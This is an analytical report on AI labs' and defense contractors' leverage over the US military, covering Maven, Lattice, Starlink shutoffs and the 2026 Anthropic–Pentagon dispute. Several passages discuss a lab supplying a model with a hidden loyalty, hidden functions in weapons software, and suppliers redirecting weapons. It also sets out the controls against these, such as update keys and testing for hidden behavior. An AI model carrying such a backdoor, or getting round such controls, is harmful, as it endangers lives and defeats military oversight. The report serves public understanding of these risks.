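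This arrangement gave OpenAI experience with a weapons system but no right to operate it. OpenAI became less dependent on Anduril for access to the Pentagon when it signed its own agreement in the spring of 2026 to supply AI for classified networks. Google, Nvidia, SpaceX and others also signed agreements.

In May 2025 Meta and Anduril said that they would design headsets for soldiers, combining Meta's display technology and AI with Anduril's Lattice software, and that the project would be privately funded. That October Anduril unveiled EagleEye, a family of helmets and glasses it was developing with Meta and other companies. The partnership supports Anduril's work on the Army's headset project.

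Meta could gain more practical influence over Anduril from the headset project than OpenAI did from the drone defense project, because replacing a display or a chip can mean redesigning the whole headset. The difficulty of replacing parts would help Meta in a dispute over price or delivery. Changing what a soldier saw would require tampering with the software, and Anduril and the Army would both have chances to find the change.

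Defense firms can become dependent on one another in the same way. The maritime drone maker Saildrone, like Shield AI, relies on Palantir for important components. Palantir does not need to own shares in either company to have some influence over it. An AI lab whose model became just as important to several weapons companies could have more influence over the industry than an investor who owned 10% of one of them.

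### Supplying the model

Claude, Anthropic's model, entered classified military work largely through Palantir. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude within Palantir's software, on systems accredited for information classified up to the secret level. Palantir later made Claude available in military systems including Maven. The partnership gave Anthropic customers it would have struggled to reach alone and let Palantir offer a leading model without training one.

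A lab that supplies a model influences how it answers questions, which requests it refuses and how well it works. The lab could also supply a model with a secret loyalty, without owning any part of a defense firm. But the lab does not choose the military's targets, and it may be unable to see what people ask the model to do on a customer's classified system. The contractor can also design its software to work with several models. The future of Anthropic's models in Palantir's products became uncertain in 2026, when the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic from defense work. Palantir needed government business, so it had a strong reason to find a replacement.

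OpenAI has a narrower role in the drone swarm contest, which the Defense Innovation Unit and a special operations group for autonomous warfare launched in January 2026. In Applied Intuition's winning proposal, an OpenAI model only translates a commander's spoken orders into instructions for other software. If a commander tells the swarm to search the east bank of a river, the model has to get the place and the task right, and other software then decides how the drones will fly.

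A mistake in that translation could send drones to the wrong bank, even though the model neither flies them nor selects targets. OpenAI has said that its technology will not be used for autonomous weapons, but a model that passes orders to an armed swarm would be part of the weapon's command system. Applied Intuition could show the commander the translated order for approval before sending it. This would help catch mistakes and make it harder for a hidden flaw in the model to change an order unnoticed.

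A defense firm can replace a model most easily when the model does one well-defined job, as in the drone contest. Replacement becomes harder as engineers build more of a product around one model's strengths and test everything with it. A lab's influence therefore depends partly on choices the defense firm makes years before any dispute, such as whether it spends money to keep a second model ready.

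### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX now combines rockets, communications satellites and a frontier AI lab. It acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, on February 2, 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI had acquired the social network X in 2025. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. SpaceX went public in June, in an offering that Wiredesk put at a record $75 billion.

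Elon Musk controls the combined company. In the May filing, he held 12.3% of the Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which have ten. This gave him 85.1% of the votes, investingLive (2026) reported. Class B shareholders also elect most of the board, so Musk could choose most of the directors even without a majority of all votes, as long as he kept a majority of the Class B votes. No founder of Palantir has this much power, because each needs at least one other founder to agree.

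SpaceX launches satellites for the Pentagon, and Toh and Ayoub found that it was the youngest of the 40 largest contractors by defense revenue in 2025. The Pentagon has approved xAI's Grok for its classified systems. Musk can decide how much money and computing power xAI receives, and could order SpaceX's engineers to build products around Grok without negotiating with an outside lab.

The merger also removes a possible check. When a contractor buys a model from another company, the contractor's engineers have a reason to test the model and report faults. xAI's and SpaceX's engineers now ultimately work for the same person. They can still refuse improper orders or warn the government, but they have less independence than engineers at two separate companies. SpaceX also plans to use Nasdaq's exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder, which free it from some of the usual requirements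 for independent directors.

Even so, SpaceX does not have an armed force. Its strongest leverage is its ability to delay launches or restrict communications, which became controversial over Starlink service in Ukraine. The government has leverage too. During a public quarrel in June 2025, President Trump threatened to end Musk's government contracts. Musk responded that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which carries NASA astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Neither man carried out his threat, and SpaceX kept flying for the government.

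Musk already controlled SpaceX, a defense contractor, when it bought the lab, so he did not need to win control of a contractor from anyone else. The merger is therefore good evidence that one person can lawfully own both an AI lab and a defense contractor, but weaker evidence that a lab could take over an independent firm such as Anduril.

### What the government reviews when ownership changes

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, both American and foreign buyers must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before most large acquisitions, including those of defense firms. They must then usually wait 30 days while antitrust officials decide whether to investigate. In 2026 the basic threshold for notification was about $134 million. The officials assess whether the deal may substantially reduce competition, and they consult the Pentagon about defense companies.

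Antitrust review can stop an American buyer. In January 2022 the FTC sued to prevent Lockheed Martin from buying Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes missile engines. The FTC argued that Lockheed could deny engines to rival missile makers, and Lockheed abandoned the purchase the next month. An AI lab that tried to buy Anduril might face a similar objection, since it could refuse to supply its model to Anduril's competitors or keep other labs' models out of Anduril's Lattice software.

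Antitrust law protects competition, but a deal can give someone dangerous political power without reducing competition. The rules requiring companies to notify the antitrust agencies of deals also have gaps. They exempt purchases of up to 10% of a company's voting shares if the buyer is purely a passive investor, and they do not cover nonvoting shares, such as Meta's in Scale AI. They also generally exempt deals between companies in which the same person already holds at least half the votes, so a founder who controls both an AI lab and a weapons maker can often combine them without notifying the agencies.

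The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, examines foreign purchases for threats to national security. It can review a foreign investor's purchase of control over an American business, as well as some smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology, such as those that give the investor a board seat or access to technical secrets. The president can block a deal. CFIUS has no authority over purchases by American buyers that are under American control.

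Some apparently American buyers have foreign investors. For example, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. A minority stake like this does not automatically make an AI company a foreign buyer, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) looks at whether foreign investors can control the buyer. Special voting rights or vetoes could therefore matter more than the percentage they own.

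A company that handles classified information must also have a facility security clearance. The Pentagon's security agency checks whether foreign owners could use their influence to obtain secrets or interfere with classified work. If they could, it may require the company to put American citizens with clearances on its board, limit the foreign owner's access to information, or transfer the owner's votes to approved trustees. The agency has to assess stakes such as Hanwha's investment in Shield AI.

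An American buyer does not face those restrictions on foreign owners, but the clearance system still applies. A parent company normally needs a clearance at least as high as its subsidiary's, unless the companies formally exclude it from the subsidiary's classified information. The new chair and chief executive may also need personal clearances. These checks could keep an untrustworthy owner away from secrets, but they do not test whether the owner would gain too much power. An owner excluded from classified information may still collect the subsidiary's profits and choose its directors.

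The government also has some control over who takes over its contracts, because federal law generally forbids companies to transfer them. If Anduril sold a factory and the contract to run it, the buyer would normally need the government to sign a novation agreement, which accepts the buyer in Anduril's place, and the government could refuse. But if someone bought Anduril's shares, Anduril would remain the same legal company and keep its contracts, usually without a novation. Under an Other Transaction agreement, the treatment of a new owner depends on the agreement's terms.

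| Check | Does it apply to a purely American buyer? | What officials examine |
|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Yes, above the size thresholds and with some exemptions | Competition |
| CFIUS review | No | Foreign threats to national security |
| Foreign-ownership rules for cleared firms | No, though the parent company and its leaders may need clearances | Foreign influence and access to secrets |
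| Consent to transfer a contract | Usually only if the buyer takes over the contract itself and not the company's shares | Whether the new contractor can do the work |

If an American AI lab with no controlling foreign investors bought all of Anduril's shares for $90 billion, it would have to notify the antitrust agencies and arrange the necessary security clearances. It would not need approval from CFIUS, and Anduril's standard contracts would continue without a novation. If the Pentagon objected to the new owner for reasons unrelated to competition or secrets, it would have to rely mainly on its power as a customer. It could stop placing orders or end contracts early, but only if it could manage without Anduril's products.

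## Who controls weapons and targeting software after delivery

Whether the Pentagon can manage without a supplier depends on what it can do with the products it already has. A rifle still fires if its maker goes out of business, but a drone may need a satellite link, a software license, regular updates and help from the maker's engineers. A supplier that controls any of these can degrade or disable the drone. That gives the company the power to withhold a system, but to gain an armed force it would need the power to direct one, which means choosing a target and getting the weapon to hit it.

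### One strike, step by step

Suppose American officers want to find and destroy a missile launcher. With Palantir's Maven Smart System, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones and radars collect data, and Maven displays it in one place. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.
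2. Computer vision software searches the images. When it finds a possible launcher in live video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.
3. A user selects the launcher and nominates it as a target.
4. Officers in the chain of command approve or reject the strike.
5. Maven compares the weapons within reach, for example by how soon each could strike, and recommends one. Officers may also look at this comparison before they approve the strike.
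6. A unit receives the order and fires.
7. Analysts judge the damage, and Maven can store their assessment.

Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop this process in a series of exercises that began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. The system has since become much faster. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* puts its capacity at up to 1,000 target nominations an hour.

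Frontier labs' models are used mainly in the first three steps. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven system at Central Command. Computer vision finds objects in pictures, while a language model can summarize written reports. Both can affect which targets an officer sees without being connected to a weapon.

Anduril's Lattice software mostly moves data between the steps from detecting a target to acting on it. In a naval exercise in July 2026, a seabed sonar detected an underwater drone and Lattice passed its track to the Navy's own command system, where an operator could decide how to respond, according to a company press release in Seapower, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026). Lattice can also be more directly involved in operating weapons. The Army chose it in November 2025 for shooting down drones, according to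 the OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025), and a version of it flies Anduril's own aircraft.

Shield AI's Hivemind runs aboard the aircraft, in the sixth step. It has flown a modified fighter jet, a Navy target drone and an Airbus helicopter, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. If Maven recommended sending a drone, Hivemind would control its flight there.

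### What human approval involves

The Army's TITAN, a vehicle-mounted ground station that Palantir and Anduril build, illustrates the approval step. Its AI filters data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors and recommends targets for long-range weapons. An analyst approves or rejects each one, and a commander then decides whether to fire. Major Dell Barnes, a product manager for the system, told reporters that there would always be a human "on the loop." This phrase usually means that a system can run on its own within set limits while a person watches and can intervene (Lawrence, 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). Barnes also called the analyst the approving authority for every target, which is a stricter arrangement. The difference matters a great deal if the analyst is tired or has hundreds of targets to review.

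A Palantir representative gave the defense publisher Janes an example of an automated strike with an even smaller human role. The software would do everything up to the last step, and the pilot would only have to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

People who work with Maven disagree about whether it is a weapon. Palantir officials say that sending coordinates to a fighter jet is different from releasing a bomb. General Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander, answered "Oh, absolutely" when asked whether Maven was a weapons system, according to Hvylya, which relayed a WIRED report. He expected the whole process to become automated eventually. The label could affect how strictly the Pentagon tests the software and trains its users, though Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has its own definitions.

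### Who can change or stop each layer

Contracts differ, but usually an operator can stop a single action, the owner of the military network can shut down a whole system, and the supplier's engineers can change how the system works.

| Layer | The operator | The military network's owner | The supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Can reject a recommendation | Can cut off users or data, or refuse an update | Palantir writes new versions and provides support staff |
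| A lab's model inside Maven | Can ignore its answers | Can remove it | The lab writes new versions, and can cut off access directly if it hosts the model |
| Lattice as a data layer | Can fall back on radio or telephone | Can disconnect any product or user | Anduril writes new versions and helps other firms connect |
| Hivemind on a drone | Can change the mission while the link works | Can ground the aircraft or load other software | Shield AI writes new versions |
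| Starlink | Can switch to another link, if there is one | Can buy service elsewhere | SpaceX can limit or end service from its own network |

SpaceX has the strongest position of the suppliers in this table because it keeps control of its satellites. The Army can run a copy of Lattice on its own computers, but a brigade cannot take delivery of a satellite network. The other suppliers' power depends much more on details such as where the software runs and who may install updates.

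Hosting especially affects how much control frontier labs keep over their models. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can see requests, change the model quickly or refuse to serve a customer. A copy on a classified military network is much harder for the lab to reach. Whether Anthropic could alter such a copy became an issue in its 2026 court fight with the Pentagon.

### What suppliers keep and what the government can hold

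A supplier's control over delivered software usually comes from the software's need for updates. When an enemy changes its radio jamming or the Army buys a new radio, someone has to adapt the program. If the supplier refuses, the old version keeps running but gradually becomes less useful. An expired license could stop it much sooner. A supplier can act fastest when it hosts the software, because the software runs on the supplier's own equipment and the customer doesn't have to cooperate.

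Company engineers often know why a system behaves strangely when the manual does not explain it, and a unit in combat can't wait months for a replacement team to learn. Source code, the text from which programmers build the software, would let the military make its own repairs, but only if the contract gave it the right to use the code and it had people who understood it. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always gets enough data from proprietary systems even to monitor how well they perform. They also note that American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that proved difficult to repair.

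The government can counter each of these means of control. It can run software on isolated networks, which outsiders cannot reach over the internet, and test every update before installing it. It can keep its own copies of the software, along with the cryptographic keys that a weapon checks before it accepts new software. It can own the standards for connecting products, so that a second supplier's software works with them. But isolation delays urgent fixes, and a second supplier costs money even when the military doesn't need it.

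The Pentagon still depends on companies for some of the computing that such independence requires. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the department could not train models on classified data in commercial data centers. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol wanted Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program to build data centers that the government owns and contractors operate. Owning the building would keep a contractor from selling it or cutting off its power. The contractor's staff would still run the machines, so the government would need its own people who could take over.

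### The drone wingman, with software sold separately

The Air Force has gone further than most of the military in limiting its dependence on any one supplier. It buys its drone wingmen separately from the software that flies their missions. The two connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of technical standards that the government owns. An aircraft and a program that both follow A-GRA should work together, whoever made them.

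The Air Force has flight-tested aircraft with software from other companies. Anduril's Fury took off running Shield AI's Hivemind and switched to Anduril's Lattice during the same flight, ExecutiveGov reports, citing Air & Space Forces Magazine. General Atomics' Dark Merlin has flown with software from RTX's Collins Aerospace. These flights are good evidence that the Air Force can replace an aircraft's software, at least in a test. In a war, crews would also need training and confidence in how the new software behaved.

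Anduril, Shield AI and Collins are competing over two six-month periods to become the main software supplier for the Air Force's CCA drones. The Air Force plans to choose one by summer 2027. It can still order licenses from any of the six companies in its software pool after that, and after three years it plans a large fly-off to decide whether to stay with the winner, Colonel Timothy Helfrich said (DefenseScoop, *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*, 2026). The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs, which it will judge partly by performance in combat (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*).

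If Shield AI won and later refused to support a mission, the Air Force could, license permitting, keep flying the version it had while it prepared Lattice or the Collins software. Shield AI would lose fees and probably its place in the program. But the threat of replacement depends on the other companies keeping their engineers on the project for years after losing. The fly-off gives them a reason to do so, but an option to buy a license is worth little if those engineers have moved to other work.

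If Anduril won, the Air Force could still replace Anduril's software but would need the company for the Fury's spare parts and repairs. General Atomics' aircraft is a partial alternative, but the Air Force does not plan to admit any other airframe makers to this first round of the program. Anduril would also have reason not to withhold parts, because doing so could put its other contracts at risk.

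Even when the Air Force buys some software separately, other software remains tied to the aircraft. In April 2026 a Dark Merlin prototype crashed after its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. General Atomics corrected the software, and the drone was flying again about a month later. An autopilot that keeps an aircraft stable has to fit that aircraft closely, so the Air Force probably could not replace it as easily as the program that chooses a route or a formation.

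The Air Force has published the A-GRA standard for industry to use and says it prevents vendor lock-in, a buyer's dependence on a hard-to-replace supplier (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*). An open standard weakens a supplier's power to withhold software but does much less to protect against a hidden function. It specifies what information passes between the program and the aircraft, but it doesn't reveal what the program might do with that information under unusual conditions. To learn that, the Air Force needs source code and long testing. Having several suppliers could also help, because engineers could run two suppliers' programs through the same simulated missions and look for behavior that only one showed.

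### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX provides the best evidence that a private company can affect a battle by withholding a service. Ukraine began using Starlink within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, for purposes ranging from government records to aiming artillery. In late September, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the Kherson region, Elon Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage there, according to three people who described the order to Reuters (Insurance Journal, 2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

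Soldiers near the front lost communications, and drones watching Russian forces lost their connection. A Ukrainian military official said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later took Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the shutoff delayed the offensive but did not defeat it. The three people thought Musk feared that Ukrainian success would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, a fear some senior US officials shared. It is not certain that Musk gave the order. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but did not identify an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing.

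A better-known story, that Musk had Starlink disabled in Crimea to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, rests on weaker evidence. It came from his biographer Walter Isaacson, who conceded that his account was flawed after Musk said that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to turn it on. For the planned attack, the refusal had much the same effect as a shutoff. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to keep Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks.

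SpaceX had unusual freedom in 2022 because the Pentagon did not sign an agreement to pay for Ukraine's service until mid-2023. A contract gives the customer a claim in court and the supplier revenue to lose, but it did not remove SpaceX's leverage. During the Iran war in 2026, SpaceX executives told the Pentagon that it was paying about $5,000 for each terminal guiding American attack drones, but receiving service worth closer to $25,000. SpaceX raised the price, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026). It could press for more money because the military was at war and had no comparable network to switch to. Nobody has reported that SpaceX cut those drones off.

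SpaceX's control has also helped Ukraine. Russian forces had smuggled in Starlink terminals and were putting them on drones. By January 31, 2026, Ukraine had introduced emergency measures that blocked the signal to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometers an hour, and two days later its defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that only registered terminals would keep working, according to The Insider. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* reports that Russian military bloggers complained bitterly. The speed limit also disconnected fast Ukrainian drones, even registered ones. Some Ukrainian units briefly had problems because someone had typed terminal numbers in Cyrillic instead of Latin letters, according to NV's *Russian battlefield operations crippled after Starlink service cut*.

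Several governments have concluded that they need a second satellite network. Taiwan is developing its own satellites, partly because of Musk's business interests in China, and Poland pays for Starlink but also uses other systems. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said, "In wartime, you want redundancy." A supplier that withholds service may have less power the next time, but alternative satellite networks take many years to build.

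Starlink can fail without anyone deciding to withhold it. In July 2025, a software problem caused a global outage of several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that Starlink was down along the entire front. During another outage that August, two dozen US Navy drone boats drifted off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes Navy tests in April 2025 in which Starlink could not carry enough data to control many vehicles at once. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, responded that the department used several resilient systems. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thought the benefits of a cheap network with almost global coverage outweighed the risk.

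### The Army's memo on Anduril's command system

The military gains little from possessing a system if it can't tell what the software is doing. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril $99.6 million to lead a team building a prototype of its new command system, Next Generation Command and Control, for the 4th Infantry Division. Minadeo (2025), in *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*, reported that the design has four layers: transport, which carries the signals, and above it infrastructure, data and applications. Anduril's team, which included Palantir and Microsoft, was field-testing a version within eight weeks.

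On September 5 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, warned colleagues in an internal memo to treat it as "very high risk." Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify "that the software itself is secure." Anyone with an account could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. One outside company's application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that needed examination, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

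Chiulli worried mainly that an enemy could get in and stay unnoticed. The same weakness would make it hard to catch a company employee who looked at data or changed something without permission. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that this happened.

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process to find and reduce such risks. According to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), Anduril's Palmer Luckey said the fix had been to turn on features that Lattice already had but the first prototype lacked, and he accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith.

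The Army then made security checks part of the project. By August 2026 its teams were scanning new software continuously, and officials said every application went through code scans and technical reviews before soldiers used it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that Army Cyber Command had spent a year testing the system's defenses and giving the developers its findings. These checks improve on the situation in the memo, but the people vouching for them also run the program, and a scan designed to find ordinary programming mistakes could miss a function hidden on purpose.

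The early problems are common in prototypes, and the Army found them before a war. But the Army will depend more on the system as it gives up the old one, and after a few years fewer soldiers will remember how to run a division without the new one. Lawrence reported that III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the basic layers in September 2026 and became the first unit to replace an older network with them. Several companies, including Palantir, Raft and Striveworks, have helped build the common data layer, but Lattice, which Anduril owns, is at its center (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*).

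### Drone boats that stopped in the water

During a May 2025 exercise off California, the Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats steered by Lattice. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation. The drifting boats were a hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them to shore.

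Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, citing the same investigation, recounts that four sailors criticized Anduril in unusually strong terms in a routine report after the exercise. It adds that Navy personnel wrote that the company's representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot," and presented the failures as a normal part of testing. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established contractors were trying to knock the company down.

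Both explanations can be partly true. Other firms' boats have had accidents too. Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California in July 2025 and another crashed into it, in an incident involving boats from the rival makers Saronic and BlackSea. Tests are meant to find such faults, and a boat that stops when something goes wrong is safer than one that keeps going.

The idle boats also show how software failure can affect control. The Navy had the boats, the crews and the legal authority, but it could not use the boats for a night, and nobody at Anduril gained control of them either. A plotter who depended on the same software would face the same faults, and one failed launch could persuade everyone else to stay loyal.

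### Maven in the Iran war

Maven shows how quickly the military can come to depend on a program. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026. By September, after the start of the US war with Iran, the number had passed 100,000, and the Pentagon was extending it to every command and to the National Guard Bureau. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day.

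Many teams worked in parallel, so four minutes per target was not the time each officer had. Even so, at this pace the military could hardly return to older methods mid-war without striking far fewer targets. This gives Palantir bargaining power, but the company would have strong reasons not to use it, because refusing to support Maven during the fighting would also have put American troops at risk and probably ended its government business.

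One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company could be right even if Maven was involved, because a program that works as designed will still pass along an old record that lists a building as a military site. Someone would have to check the record before the strike, and there is less time to do that when targets come faster.

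According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If so, the maker of a model in the targeting system could not find out how the military had used it, let alone choose the targets. Nobody in these accounts suggests that Palantir or Anthropic ordered an attack. It is unclear how far officers relied on what the software showed them.

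### From withholding a system to directing it

There is no public evidence that SpaceX, Palantir, Anduril or Shield AI has ever turned a weapon in military hands against a target the company chose. Stopping a weapon from working is much easier than directing a strike, because a company only has to cut off one thing the weapon needs, such as a satellite connection. Directing a strike requires a working sensor, a network that accepts the order, and a weapon that someone has already fueled and armed. The military controls most of these and employs people at each step who can object.

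A supplier might influence a strike without ordering it. An officer choosing among twenty possible targets will tend to start at the top of the list, and whoever writes the ranking software affects the order. If the accounts of Minab are correct, human reviewers accidentally approved bad information, so they might approve deliberately false information too. But the supplier would be influencing officers who were already looking for enemy targets in a foreign country. Getting them to attack their own government would be much harder, and Maven's records could later expose the tampering.

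More autonomy would narrow the gap between the two powers, because the same kind of update that fixes a drone's navigation could change whose orders it follows. The military can make such a change harder by holding the keys for updates and testing each version for hidden behavior before installing it. It can also require the drone to accept orders only from the military's network, and keep a way to ground the fleet without relying on the supplier's code.

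These measures protect against a company more than against a president or a defense secretary. If the military held every copy of the software and every key, no supplier could shut down a system that officials were using unlawfully. SpaceX's power over Starlink is alarming because it can let one man limit an ally's offensive, but a company's ability to refuse can also be one of the few outside checks on how a government uses force.

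## What the Anthropic dispute shows about an AI company's leverage over the military

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from defense systems on security grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in March that the government had never before applied that label to an American company. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits made emails, memos and sworn statements public, so outsiders know much more about this dispute than about SpaceX's decisions on Starlink.

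### From the first contract to the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on facts neither side disputed. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, largely through Palantir's software. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

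Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial rules. By January 2026 they allowed users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its workforce. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon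 move to another supplier.

On January 9, 2026, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" term to every Pentagon contract for AI services. The term overrides the AI maker's own policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating Claude as too dangerous to use, or treat Claude as essential and make Anthropic supply it without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry.

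Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely.

### The designation

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." US forces used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the next day.

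The paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page risk assessment dated March 2 by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, and a designation that Hegseth signed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dated that order March 5, while the appeals court dated it March 6, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

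In the assessment, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms restricted the military more than the law did and that the company had become hostile in the press. He also accused it of seeking an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions.

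Michael's last complaint was that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation. He was referring to a remark an Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and each led to a separate court case.

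| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | The head of any executive agency |
| The risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
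| Result | Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 | A divided panel ruled for the Pentagon on September 25 |

Both laws let officials keep a risky supplier out of sensitive computer systems. Under the older law, the secretary must first decide that no less intrusive measure would work and explain this to Congress. The 2018 act normally requires an agency to warn the company and let it respond, but Hegseth relied on an exception that lets the agency act first if national security urgently requires it.

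*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 act allows an excluded company to go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The older law has no such procedure, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in an ordinary trial court, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It filed both cases on March 9.

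In the first rulings, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude under the 2018 act even while Lin's injunction was in force.

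### Judge Lin's ruling against the government

In her final ruling of August 27, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Amodei's public criticism concerned how the government should use AI, a matter of public interest. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties a day after his statement. In their posts, they attacked the company's politics and its "arrogance." Michael, in his assessment, listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons for distrusting it.

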